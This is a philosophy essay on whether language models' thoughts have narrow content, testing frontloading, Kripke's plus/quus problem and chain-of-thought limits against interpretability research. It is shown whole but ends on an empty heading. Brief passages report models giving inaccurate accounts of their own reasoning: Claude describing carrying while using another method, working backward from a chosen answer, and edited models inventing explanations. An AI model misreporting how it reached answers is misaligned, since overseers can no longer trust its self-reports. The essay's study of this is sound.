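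The user of a cosmoscope still brings a lifetime of empirical beliefs with her. To get rid of them, Chalmers appeals to the Frontloading Principle: if evidence E justifies someone in believing M, then she can know "if E, then M" with a justification that doesn't depend on E. She can suspend judgment about E, suppose E, conclude M, and then drop the supposition. She is left with the conditional, and she has used E only as a supposition.

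Donaldson's example is Aurel, who has never been to Australia but knows from maps and photographs that there is an opera house in Sydney. Let E be all of Aurel's empirical evidence. By the principle, he can know "if E, then there is an opera house in Sydney" without relying on E, and therefore without relying on experience at all. The argument for a priori scrutability uses the same move:

1. The thinker can know "if D, then S" on the basis of her total evidence E.
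2. By frontloading, she can know "if D and E, then S" without relying on E.
3. Since E was all her evidence, she can know this a priori.
4. D already implies E, because a complete description of her world covers everything she has seen and read.
5. So she can know "if D, then S" a priori.

Step 4 holds only where the description agrees with her evidence. At a scenario centred on Isaac Newton, D contradicts what she remembers of this morning, so "if D and E, then S" is trivially true whatever S is. Because intensions must have values at such scenarios too, Chalmers has to rely there on a companion argument that someone who suspends all her other empirical beliefs can still see that if D is the case, then S is.

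Donaldson finds the case for the principle powerful but sees two ways to resist it. Some good methods of reasoning may not be available under a supposition, and it may be impossible to suspend judgment about all of one's evidence at once. The second worry is about psychology when it concerns a person, but it is more serious for a network because we don't yet know what suspending the effects of training would involve.

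Aurel's conditional is also not conclusive, because an elaborate practical joke could have produced all of his maps and photographs. A complete description would settle whether there was a joke, but deRosset argues that it would leave other gaps. Suppose a non-physical "caloric fluid" fits the role of temperature better than molecular motion does. The cosmoscope shows no such fluid, but it wouldn't show one even if it existed. The "that's all" clause rules out ghosts by requiring that all positive truths (truths that no addition to the world could make false) follow from the rest. On deRosset's analysis, neither claims about what temperature is nor their negations are positive, so the clause doesn't settle them. The scientists ruled out hidden causes of this kind by preferring a simple causal structure. Chalmers replies that PQTI describes a simple world, and deRosset answers that we need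 simplicity in this particular respect.

A human preference for simple explanations looks like a rule of reasoning, so it can be left out of the antecedent when the evidence is moved there. A network's preference for simple explanations, however, probably comes partly from its architecture and partly from training on many accounts of simple explanations that succeeded. We can't use the frontloading argument to decide whether that preference counts as evidence or as a rule, because the argument assumes that we have already separated the two.

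### What to put in E

The obvious candidate for a network's E is its training text. D implies it, since the text is stored in files in the world that D describes. We can handle the fiction and lies in the text by limiting E to the claim that people wrote these sentences.

But the text also produced the model's disposition to infer *q* from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*". If we move everything that came from the text into the antecedent, only the untrained network remains, and it can't derive anything from any premise. Adding the rules of inference to E as further premises wouldn't help. As Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895, a reasoner who has no disposition to follow a rule can't use it as a premise without another rule for applying it. Some of what training produced therefore has to remain as rules, and E can contain only the rest.

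We could separate facts from rules by their history, counting a disposition as evidence whenever factual text produced it. This would make content wide. Suppose one network learns its link between "water" and H2O from chemistry textbooks, while an engineer enters the same weights into another network by hand. Although the networks are duplicates, the first should suspend the link when it considers the XYZ-scenario, and the second need not, because it had the link from the start. Their thoughts about water would therefore have different intensions. To keep content narrow, we would have to distinguish facts from rules using the weights alone.

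### Do facts and reasoning occupy different weights?

Recent summaries of the field disagree about whether networks keep facts and reasoning separate. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) argues that the two are structurally separate, with the lower and middle layers storing facts in their MLPs (blocks of weights that process each token's vector on its own) and the upper layers being critical for multi-step reasoning and arithmetic. *Digital Metabolism* (2026) describes facts and reasoning as entangled in shared MLP weights. Experiments that alter the weights give better evidence than either summary.

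Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for weights that a model uses mainly to recite memorized text. Loss measures the error that training reduces, and curvature is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in some direction. A direction that serves one memorized passage may have high curvature for that passage but very little when averaged over many texts, while a direction that many texts share keeps a high average. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove recitation and spare general skills.

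To estimate the curvature for a weight matrix, the team ran about 20 million tokens through the model and computed two averages:

A = E[*aa*ᵀ] and G = E[*gg*ᵀ]

Here *a* is the vector of activations going into the matrix, and *g* is the gradient of the loss on the output side. Pairing an eigenvector of G (eigenvalue λᵢ) with an eigenvector of A (eigenvalue μⱼ) gives one component of the matrix, whose curvature is roughly λᵢμⱼ. In three upper layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, the team kept just enough of the highest-curvature components to make up 60 percent of the total and set the rest to zero.

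Exact recitation of memorized training passages fell from 99.9 to 3.4 percent. The edited model kept 95 to 106 percent of its original accuracy on logical reasoning, and 93 to 99 percent on questions with a source text in the prompt. It kept 74 to 86 percent on factual questions without a source, and 66 to 74 percent on mathematics.

Comparing questions with and without a source is about as close as an experiment has come to frontloading. When the edit damages a fact in the weights, the model can often still use the fact if the prompt includes it. But the edit separated what the model uses often from what it uses rarely, while the argument needs a separation between rules and evidence. Arithmetic, the standard example of a priori knowledge, suffered more than factual recall did. In one word problem the edited model wrote out the same steps as before, reached 20 + 80 + 160, and gave 220 instead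 of 260. Common facts, such as which city is a country's largest, hardly suffered, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 percent. Merullo and colleagues also warn that the flat directions may contain precise and sophisticated structure as well as memorized material.

There may not be a single list of facts to extract. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 simple facts through 105 saved stages of a model's training. They tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and judging a statement true or false. If the model kept each fact in one place, it should have been able to use a fact it could produce in one format in every other format it had mastered. It failed to do so in 47.9 percent of the 1,031 cases they could test.

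They then searched finished models for small sets of components that a model needs to recall a given fact in a given format. In one typical dataset, about countries and their languages, switching off such a set cut accuracy on the target fact and format by 29 to 89 percent. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8 percent. The search procedure rewarded sets with this profile, so the result shows that such sets exist but not that every fact can be separated this way. Even so, it makes E harder to write down, because a model may be able to give "Paris is the capital of France" as an answer to a question but not recognize it as true when asked to check the statement. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can complete it in its original context, and as known only if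 the model can answer differently worded questions about it. We would have to decide whether a fact that is encoded but not known belongs in E.

Reasoning before answering seems to reduce the fragmentation. Elhelo and colleagues tested another model on facts about landmarks. Switching off a fact's own components cut accuracy by 20 to 72 percent when the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30 percent when it wrote out its reasoning first. With reasoning, switching off the components for a different format also cut accuracy, by 11 to 31 percent, so the model was apparently drawing on several stores of the same fact. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that reflection will bring a network's knowledge together.

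Knowledge editing, which changes a particular fact in a trained model, tests separability more directly. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that one method, ROME, treats an MLP as a memory that pairs keys with values, and adds a new association by making a small change to the MLP's weight matrix. If facts were premises and the rest of the network were a reasoner, changing a fact should change the conclusions that depend on it, but often it doesn't. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes models that give the new answer when asked who the prime minister is, but don't use it when asked about the prime minister's party. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models built to reason at length often return to the old fact as they reason, and sometimes produce plausible but invented explanations to keep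 the story coherent.

There is some evidence, however, that an editor can change some facts in a model and leave its reasoning alone. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested edited versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral 3 on 500 commonsense questions, 200 mathematics problems and 500 factual claims, and found their reasoning very close to that of the originals. But frontloading would require removing all of the facts at once, and nobody has shown that what remained could still reason.

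### Neptune, arthritis and deference

Even a perfect list of facts would not settle how the network connects its words to the world. These connections can differ between people who use the same word, as with Le Verrier and his wife. Chalmers suggests that her "Neptune" picks out, roughly, whatever her husband calls "Neptune". In a scenario where an asteroid disturbs Uranus and nobody has ever used the name, "Neptune is an asteroid" is true as Le Verrier uses it, but not as his wife does.

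Chalmers adapts the standard case of deference, which Tyler Burge introduced in 1979. Bert thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. Doctors use "arthritis" only for a disease of the joints, so he is wrong. His duplicate, Twin Bert, lives where doctors use the word for a disease that also affects muscles, so his thought is true. Both men defer to the people around them, so their thoughts share an intension, as in the "bachelor" case. If Bert supposes that he lives in Twin Bert's community, he should conclude that arthritis can occur in the thigh. A specialist who doesn't defer to anyone would apply "arthritis" only to joint disease in every scenario, so "arthritis affects the joints" can be a priori for the specialist and empirical for Bert.

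A language model is trained on text by people like Bert and by people like the specialist. We might test it for deference with the prompt, "Suppose doctors have always used 'arthritis' for a disease of muscles as well as joints. Can people have it in the thigh?" A "yes" would fit deference, but it would fit equally well with a tendency to adopt any definition a user offers. It would be better to ask whether the model's earlier statement that arthritis occurs only in joints was *wrong*. Someone who defers should admit the mistake. The specialist should say that the doctors in the story use the word for something else.

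Duplicates will respond alike to these prompts. But a model may answer like the specialist after a prompt in the style of a medical journal, and like Bert after one in the style of a patients' forum. The weights contain both patterns, and nothing in them marks which one fixes what the model means. We could say that the model has two concepts and the prompt selects one, which fits Chalmers's view that intensions belong to particular thoughts. That works if the answers are stable within each context. Otherwise, we have to use something besides the weights to choose which answers express the concept.

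It would also be awkward if the model deferred about everything. Roughly, its thought that water is wet would then be true in scenarios where the stuff people call "water" has the property they call "wet". In a scenario without speakers, most of its words would pick out nothing. The model's thoughts would have narrow intensions but would mostly be about how other people talk.

### Change of mind and change of meaning

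In 2014, Schroeter questioned the step from conditional to a priori scrutability. She argued that it depends on controversial views about how we ought to answer questions of the form "what is *x*?", and that semantic externalists have good reason to reject those views. Externalists hold that a thinker's surroundings or history help determine what she means. An externalist can say, for instance, that whether a chemist's standards for what counts as water are correct depends on the liquid and the community she has actually dealt with, so she may properly revise the standards as she learns more. If she suspends everything she has learned, she may lose her grounds for any answer. Putting her beliefs back as suppositions doesn't obviously restore those grounds, because some of the beliefs helped determine what she was asking about.

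W. V. Quine raised an older and more general challenge in 1951. He argued that we could give up any statement in the face of enough surprising evidence, which seems to leave no room for the a priori. The usual reply is that someone who gives up "all bachelors are unmarried" has changed what she means by "bachelor", not what she believes about bachelors. Quine's followers then ask how to tell a change of meaning from a change of belief without assuming the notion of the a priori that they doubt.

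Chalmers answers with a test from Bayesian probability theory, which Garrett summarizes. Ask how confident the thinker is in a sentence S on the supposition that E. Then let her learn E, and see how confident she is in S afterwards. If she is ideally rational, and S has kept its meaning, the two should match:

cr₂(S) = cr₁(S | E)

If a flawless reasoner's confidence in S when she merely supposes some evidence differs from her confidence in S after she learns that evidence, the meaning of S has changed for her. Suppose she is 10 percent confident that some bachelors are married when she supposes that a strange report is true, and 90 percent confident once she has read the report. Then "bachelor" or some other word in the sentence must now mean something different to her.

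We can run something like this test on a network. We put E in the prompt of one copy to get cr₁(S | E), then train another copy on E, leave its prompt empty, and read off cr₂(S). But we already know that the two can differ for uninteresting reasons. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews work in which training a model further on "A is B" did not teach it "B is A", and in which models generalized much worse from such training than from the same kind of information in a prompt. Taken literally, the test would imply that many ordinary words change their meaning every time this happens. The sensible diagnosis is that the trained copy failed to draw an obvious conclusion, but to say so we have to know what an ideal version of the network would have concluded, which is what we wanted the test to help us find out. We can't take ideal rationality for granted, as Chalmers can in arguing against Quine,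 because we are trying to define it for a network.

Letting a model reason first brings its answers closer to the ideal in at least some cases. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) measured how much weight three models gave to evidence about a series of tosses. When the models answered directly, they gave a full record of 64 tosses the weight that 17 to 30 observations should get, and a summary of the same tosses the weight of anywhere from 16 to 107. After a reasoning step, they gave both the weight of 58 to 67. We know this is an improvement because the correct number is 64. There was no correct number to compare their answers with when the prompt simply told the models the rate, and there is none for evidence about what to call a strange liquid.

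## Extending the network's dispositions: the problem of addition

The simplest proposal about a network's ideal verdicts is that they are the answers the network is disposed to give when nothing interferes. Arithmetic is a good test of this proposal because it has correct answers that anyone can check. A disposition is a tendency to do something in suitable conditions. A fragile glass is disposed to break when struck, even when it is packed in foam. Likewise, a network that usually answers "125" to 68 + 57 is disposed to do so, even if an unlucky sample produces a different answer.

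The proposal doesn't require us to divide a network into facts and rules. It also seems compatible with narrow content, because duplicates share all their dispositions. But philosophers have long argued about whether people's dispositions can determine what they mean. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) gives the best-known argument that they can't, with addition as its main example.

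### Plus and quus

Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, *quus*:

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5 otherwise

Since 68 is not less than 57, 68 quus 57 is 5. According to the sceptic, she should answer 5 if she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has. She can't refute this by pointing to her past sums, because 20 plus 30 and 20 quus 30 are both 50.

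Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy, but asks which fact about her makes it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic grants her perfect access to all the facts about her mind and past behaviour, so her problem isn't a lack of evidence. An engineer who can read every weight in a network is in much the same position.

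She might say that she learned a procedure of putting two heaps together and counting the result. Kripke's reply, quoted in the lecture notes *Skepticism About Meaning 2*, is that she has also used "count" only finitely many times. Perhaps she meant "quount" by it. To quount a heap is to count it normally, unless it was formed by joining two heaps and either had 57 or more items. In that case, the answer is 5.

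Appealing to her dispositions does better because they cover sums she has never done. If she would have answered 125 all along, she meant addition. Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are too long for her to take in during her lifetime. We can redefine quus so that it agrees with addition for every pair she could handle and gives 5 for the rest. Her dispositions fit this new function as well as they fit addition. For a network, we can say roughly where the new function could diverge from addition. If each digit takes one token, a context window of 100,000 tokens has no room for two numbers of 60,000 digits each.

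She also makes mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry, her dispositions match some function other than addition. The simple dispositional theory then implies that she means that other function and calculates it perfectly, so no disposition can count as a disposition to make mistakes.

Kripke's deepest objection is that meaning addition concerns what a person *should* answer, whereas a disposition concerns only what she *will* answer. Many philosophers doubt that meaning is normative in any strong sense, including Anandi Hattiangadi, whose case against thoughts in language models was discussed earlier. But even if they are right, an ideal verdict is what a thinker ought to conclude, so a theory of ideal verdicts needs some way to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

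### An adder that drops its carries

Suppose a network adds correctly whenever both numbers have at most three digits. With anything longer, it adds each column separately, writes the last digit of each sum and drops the carry. For 5,999 + 3,001, the columns from right to left give 10, 9, 9 and 8, so the network writes 8,990. The correct answer is 9,000. This failure is plausible because language models normally write the leading digit first, and here that digit depends on a carry that starts in the units column and passes through the tens and hundreds.

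We can describe this network as meaning addition by "+" and making errors with long numbers. Or we can describe it as meaning a function that we might call *splus*, and calculating it correctly. Where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the digits of *a* and *b*, counted from the right starting at *i* = 0:

- *a* splus *b* = *a* + *b*, if both numbers are below 1,000
- *a* splus *b* = the sum over all columns *i* of 10ⁱ × ((*a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ) mod 10) otherwise

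("Mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10, which is the last digit.)

Both descriptions allow for interference. If an unlucky sample makes the network write 787 for 412 + 365, that is a mistake either way. Suppose we remove all such slips, and the network then writes 8,990 for 5,999 + 3,001 every time. We still have to correct this answer to 9,000 if the network means addition, but not if it means splus. The weights are the same in both cases, but the thought the network expresses with "5,999 + 3,001 = 8,990" has an intension that is false at every scenario if it means addition and true at every scenario if it means splus.

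Choosing the description with the fewest errors would always favour splus, which fits the network perfectly. Addition fits it badly for long numbers, because only about 7 percent of random pairs of four-digit numbers can be added without carrying, and the share shrinks as the numbers get longer. Yet most of us would say that a child who gave the same answers was adding and needed help with carrying.

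We might instead require only a mostly good record. Boghossian, criticizing Kripke in 1989, suggested that we may say someone means addition if he has given the sum as his answer to most of the questions he has been asked so far. He offered this as a rough description of how we talk, but it would make a poor definition of content. A primary school might use one copy of the network and a bank another. The school's copy would have a good record and the bank's a bad one, so the two copies would mean different things by "+" because of who had been using them.

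### Extra brain matter and broken machines

A defender of dispositions will want to idealize. On this view, someone means addition if she would give the sum under ideal conditions, with enough memory and a long enough life. Kripke replies that we have no idea what she would do if somebody stuffed her head with extra brain matter. She might go mad, or start to quadd. We could stipulate that the changes give her the means to carry out her intentions, but then we need to know already whether she intends to add or to quadd. For the three-digit adder, the same stipulation leads to 9,000 if we assume that the network means addition and to 8,990 if we assume that it means splus. (Real engineers can give a network more memory or longer reasoning, but what they then observe is the behaviour of a changed system.)

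Kripke applied the argument to machines in a long footnote, and more fully in a 1984 lecture that *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) reconstructs from a transcript. Kripke's target was functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of. A functionalist might say that multiplying in one's head is running a certain kind of program.

Part of the difficulty is memory. A finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can add numbers of any length if it receives the digits from right to left, because it only has to remember whether to carry one. But no finite automaton can multiply arbitrarily long numbers, because longer numbers require it to remember more. So if our brains are finite automata, no procedure they run gives the right product in every case.

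An abstract program with unlimited memory gives every product, but any physical machine that runs it will eventually break down. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as multiplication for numbers below some *N* larger than the number of particles in the visible universe, and zero for anything else. A machine that multiplies until it wears out fits both functions. Burgess considers the most important point in the lecture to be that malfunctioning isn't a physical property of an object. A machine malfunctions only relative to a program that it ought to be running, so saying that it would have kept multiplying if it hadn't malfunctioned presupposes that it ought to multiply. A dropped carry, for example, is a malfunction in an adder but normal operation in a splus machine.

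We can appeal to the designer's intentions to decide what counts as an error in a pocket calculator, but not in an object that fell from the sky. A language model is somewhere in between, because its engineers want it to add but none of them wrote its method of adding. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* describes Claude models as learning their own strategies in training. And if the engineers' wishes did determine what counts as an error, content would not be narrow, because a puzzle designer who wanted a splus machine could end up with the same weights as a bank that wanted an adder.

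Philosophers disagree about how much this undermines the ordinary idea of computation. In *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987), Stabler argued that a minor elaboration of the standard account of computing a function avoids the objection. One natural elaboration requires the right outputs only while the machine operates normally, but Kripke can then ask what makes its operation normal.

*Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (Buechner 2012) defends Kripke and treats the argument about machines as a corollary of the one about dispositions. *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (Buechner 2018) extends Kripke's argument from minds to ordinary computers. One physical event can be a normal step in computing one function and a breakdown in computing another, so the number of functions a machine might be computing grows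 as it runs. If users may stipulate which function counts, someone has to decide which users get to do so. Buechner leaves that question open, and it is a hard one for a model with millions of users.

*A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) draws from similar premises the stronger conclusion that nothing physical follows a rule of logic or mathematics through its physical properties alone. Even if that is true, a system could still have narrow content if the further facts that determine which rule it follows are the same for all its duplicates.

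### How language models add

If we can't tell from a network's outputs whether it is adding or splussing, we might be able to tell from the mechanism that produces them. Researchers have looked inside several models while they add. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, 2024) describes a "bag of heuristics" in which many individual neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number in a certain range, and raise the probability of the answers that fit it. No single neuron computes the sum, but their combined contributions favor the right answer.

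Anthropic's researchers found something similar in 2025 when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. The last-digit route includes features (recurring patterns of activation) that act like entries in a lookup table. One of them responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. A sum in the nineties that ends in 5 must be 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the one. We therefore can't find out which function a model is computing by asking it about its method. Anthropic's post also describes a calculation in which the model started with the final number and then produced steps that led to it.

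Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a more unified mechanism. In the models they studied, the vector for a number lies close to a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle that repeats every 10, each unit takes up 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5, the last digit of 15.

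They call this the Clock algorithm, and they identified which layers of the model GPT-J perform it. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads (components that move information between tokens), then turn that helix into an answer. At some layers, a helix with 9 parameters fitted the activations better than a general-purpose statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

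Researchers have not yet agreed on how language models do arithmetic, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified understanding as still open. The paper reports experiments that copy the activations for a number or an operator from one sum into another to see at which layers this changes the answer.

Suppose we did have the complete mechanism, and it was the Clock. The circles determine the last two digits of a sum of any size, but only the straight line can distinguish 95 from 195. If the line is accurate only for small numbers, we could describe the model as an adder that represents size poorly or, equally well, as a machine that computes last digits and attaches a rough estimate. A bag of heuristics is no easier to idealize. Each heuristic is wrong or uninformative on its own, and the answer comes from how they interact, so we can't remove the interference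 between them and keep the rest.

The problem is sharper for the three-digit adder. Suppose a researcher finds circuitry that carries in every column, and another component that blocks the carry signal when a number has four digits. She switches off the blocking component, and the network writes 9,000. Most people would then call its original answer of 8,990 a mistake, with some justification, because one small change has restored a general method. But the blocking component is also part of the network, and a splus machine would need one like it to switch between methods.

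Suppose instead that she finds circuitry for carrying only among the first three columns. She now has no component to switch off, which makes it more tempting to say that the network computes splus. Yet a child who had learned to carry only as far as the thousands would still be adding badly. A mechanism can make one description much more natural than the other, but to call an output an error we also need a view about what the mechanism's parts are for. We might get that view from the network's training history, if training selected the carrying circuitry because it produced correct sums, but networks with the same weights can have different histories.

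### Ideal gases and distant glasses

Jerry Fodor (1990) thought Kripke was asking too much of idealization. The ideal gas law describes perfectly elastic molecules in perfectly sealed containers. Physicists use the law even though nobody knows what the world would be like if such things existed. By the same reasoning, psychologists can talk about what people would do with unlimited memory without knowing what happens to a brain with extra matter added.

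The three-digit adder differs from a gas in a way that weakens this seemingly good answer to Kripke's remark about brains. Physicists can describe the ideal conditions for a gas without first deciding what the gas is supposed to do, and real gases come closer to the ideal gas law as their pressure falls. But when we reduce the sampling noise in the adder, its answers settle on 8,990. To get 9,000, we have to remove something else, and we choose what to remove because we already believe that the network means addition.

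Boghossian, in an argument that Weir and Miller discuss, gives a more general reason to doubt that anyone can specify ideal conditions without mentioning meaning. What we come to believe depends on our other beliefs. Someone who thinks that her questioner is joking may answer 5, so the ideal conditions must exclude that belief and any other that could lead her to a wrong answer, and the list seems endless. Similarly, a network may answer 5 if the prompt leads it to imitate a careless pupil.

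In 1984, Simon Blackburn tried to extend dispositions to cases that a thinker can't reach. A glass on Earth could never reach Alpha Centauri intact, but we can still say that it would break if struck there. Similarly, Blackburn would say that Jones means addition because of the answers Jones would get if he kept repeating the procedures he is disposed to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that using a procedure already involves following a rule, which is what dispositions were meant to explain.

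It also reports a 2015 reply by Boghossian. We can imagine the same glass at Alpha Centauri with its structure unchanged, but Jones would need a brain the size of the universe to add long enough numbers. With a brain like that he could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, and nobody thinks this gives him the potential to be world champion.

Like the glass, a network would keep its dispositions at Alpha Centauri if someone copied its file to a computer there. But the problem with the three-digit adder arises for numbers we can easily give it. Extending its behaviour with short numbers gives addition, while extending its behaviour with four-digit numbers gives column sums without carries, and Blackburn's proposal doesn't specify which behaviour to extend.

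Jared Warren's 2020 account builds long calculations out of short ones. Nobody can add two numbers with a trillion digits, but anyone who can add can do each step: add two digits and any carry, write down a digit and move one column to the left. Combining the dispositions to do these steps gives the sum, and no step needs a gigantic brain. To deal with mistakes, Warren counts only what a person does in normal situations, when she is clear-headed. Her disposition must also be stable, meaning that the proportion of answers other than the sum tends towards zero as she answers more questions.

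The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that Jones could meet these conditions while meaning some other function and answering wrongly every time. To rule this out, the description of normal situations would have to include the fact that he means addition. A dispositionalist can fairly deny that such a case is possible, because on their view meaning addition just *is* having a stable disposition of this kind.

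That answer doesn't help with the three-digit adder, which drops its carries in normal situations. If we set aside slips, the proportion of its answers that differ from splus tends towards zero as it does more long sums, so by Warren's standard it means splus. Its answers about individual steps may instead support the view that it means addition. Suppose that the network answers "10" when we ask for 9 + 1 on its own, and "carry it" when we ask what to do with the 1. Combining these answers gives 9,000, while the steps it takes when it adds long numbers give 8,990. We then have to decide which dispositions count. Guardo, in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, calls this the problem of privilege and argues that philosophers have strangely neglected it.

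In 1983, David Lewis answered Kripke by appealing to something outside the thinker, the objective naturalness of properties. He held that some properties are more natural than others and that, all else being equal, we mean the more natural ones. Quadding is "worse by a disjunction", in Lewis's phrase, because it means switching to something different when the numbers get big instead of going on in the same way, as adding does. Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that applies to both physical properties and mathematical functions. Burgess compares the idea to a crystal that splits along its natural planes when tapped, and can respond only with disbelief.

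If Lewis is right, naturalness is the same for every copy of a network, so it would not make content wide. In Kripke's example, plus and quus fit the person's past sums equally well, and naturalness only has to break the tie. But splus fits the three-digit adder's outputs far better than addition does, so naturalness would have to outweigh thousands of wrong answers. We would need a rule for weighing naturalness against fit, and if that rule depended on who was interpreting the network, two copies could still differ in what they mean by "+".

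## Giving the network more time or more training

We can test what a network does with more resources, without having to imagine them as we would imagine extra brain matter for a person. An engineer can let the network write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or train it further. Both often turn wrong answers into right ones, so we might hope that the ideal verdict is the one the network would reach if the engineer kept going. The three-digit adder may write 8,990 when it answers at once and 9,000 when it first works through the columns in writing, and on this proposal we take the second answer.

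### The answer in the limit

Suppose a researcher asks a model a conditional question about a scenario. After the model has reasoned for *t* tokens, she adds "So the answer is" and records as *v*(*t*) whether "yes" or "no" is the more probable next token. She then deletes the added words and lets the model continue reasoning. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) uses a similar procedure, cutting off one piece of reasoning at successive points and measuring the accuracy of the answers from each point.

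We can define the ideal verdict as a limit. It is "yes" if there is some number *N* such that *v*(*t*) is "yes" for every *t* ≥ *N*, and likewise for "no". The model may change its answer many times before *N*. If no such *N* exists for either answer, the thought's intension is indeterminate at that scenario.

This definition doesn't mention truth, rationality or meaning. Once we fix a procedure for generating text, the limit depends only on the prompt and on what duplicates share, so the resulting content is narrow.

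If the software always picks the top-scoring token, the process eventually enters a cycle, and a limit exists if and only if the verdict is the same at every point of that cycle. To see why it must cycle, let the vocabulary contain *V* tokens and the context window hold *W* of them. Once the window is full, its contents determine the next token, and adding that token and dropping the oldest one gives the next window. There are only *V*^*W* possible windows, so within that many steps one must recur, and from then on the process repeats the same sequence forever.

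For example, a toy network might have two tokens, "yes" and "no", and a window of one token. If "no" is the top-scoring token after "yes" and "yes" is the top-scoring token after "no", the network alternates forever and has no limit. If "yes" is the top-scoring token after both, it settles immediately. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500,000 possible windows, so the bound is useless for predicting when repetition will start, but a real model can start repeating itself much sooner. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) mentions a study in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 kept returning to formulations of a problem it had already explored.

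(The count assumes that the software computes everything afresh from the text in the window. If it also keeps activations from earlier text, these are part of the state too. But they take up a finite number of bits, so the process must still repeat.)

Another difficulty is that a sliding window drops the question itself after *W* tokens of reasoning, so the software has to keep the question in place and let only the rest of the text slide. Somebody also has to decide whether to keep the model's early conclusions.

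Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a network normally gives every token, and therefore every finite text, a probability above zero. So with random sampling, the model could get from any window to any other. A random process like this on a finite set of states keeps returning to every state, so the verdict will never stop changing unless every possible window yields the same one.

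We could instead use long-run proportions, and say that the ideal verdict is "yes" if the model would answer "yes" at more than half of all points. These proportions converge, but for a process of this kind they don't depend on where it started. So if the question can drop out of the context window, the network has the same long-run verdict on every question. Keeping the question in the window avoids that absurd result, although the proportions still depend on the temperature.

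### What extra steps can compute

There are theoretical reasons to expect extra steps to help. A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so a model that answers immediately can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence, however long the input is. A model that writes tokens and reads them back can perform more. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), *T* intermediate tokens raise the number of serial computations possible from the depth of the network to *T*.

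Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. For an input of length *n*, and given standard conjectures about computational complexity, their results are roughly these:

- With no reasoning tokens, a transformer can't solve some simple sequential problems, such as deciding whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets.
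- With about log *n* tokens, it still can't solve that problem.
- With a number of tokens proportional to *n*, it can simulate any finite automaton.
- With a number of tokens polynomial in *n* (such as *n*² or *n*³), it can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

To prove that this extra power exists, they construct a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the symbol written and the direction of the next move. It adds up the earlier moves to find the machine's current position on the tape. It then has to find the last token that records a symbol written there.

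Finding it is harder than it sounds because attention computes averages. A count of *x* made at the *i*th token shows up as *x*/*i*, so the same place on the tape looks different from different points in the text. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a normalizing function φ that turns a pair of numbers into a vector of length 1:

φ(*x*/*i*, 1/*i*) = φ(*x*, 1)

The vector depends only on *x*. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the counts are equal and less than 1 otherwise, so the transformer can look up the token whose place matches.

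Multiplication is in P, so a transformer with enough steps can multiply numbers of any length, which no finite automaton can do. But the theorem proves only that there are weights that do this, so it doesn't tell us what a particular trained network would do with more steps. In the case of the adder that drops its carries, it implies only that a different network would have carried them.

The proofs also assume resources that no trained network has. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026), as in Merrill and Sabharwal's work, the numbers inside the transformer have about log(*n* + *r*) bits for an input of length *n* and *r* reasoning steps, so they become more precise as the reasoning gets longer. A real network stores its numbers in a fixed format, so with a fixed window it is a finite machine, and the repetition argument applies to it.

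*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that transformers with unlimited reasoning and memory can simulate any Turing machine, so the halting problem arises again. A network could simulate a given program and give the verdict "no" while the program is running and "yes" forever once it halts. The verdict always has a limit, but no algorithm can find that limit for every program. If the network had a finite window, we could in principle find the limit by waiting for a repetition, but such a network can't take in D.

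### Choosing how to extend the memory

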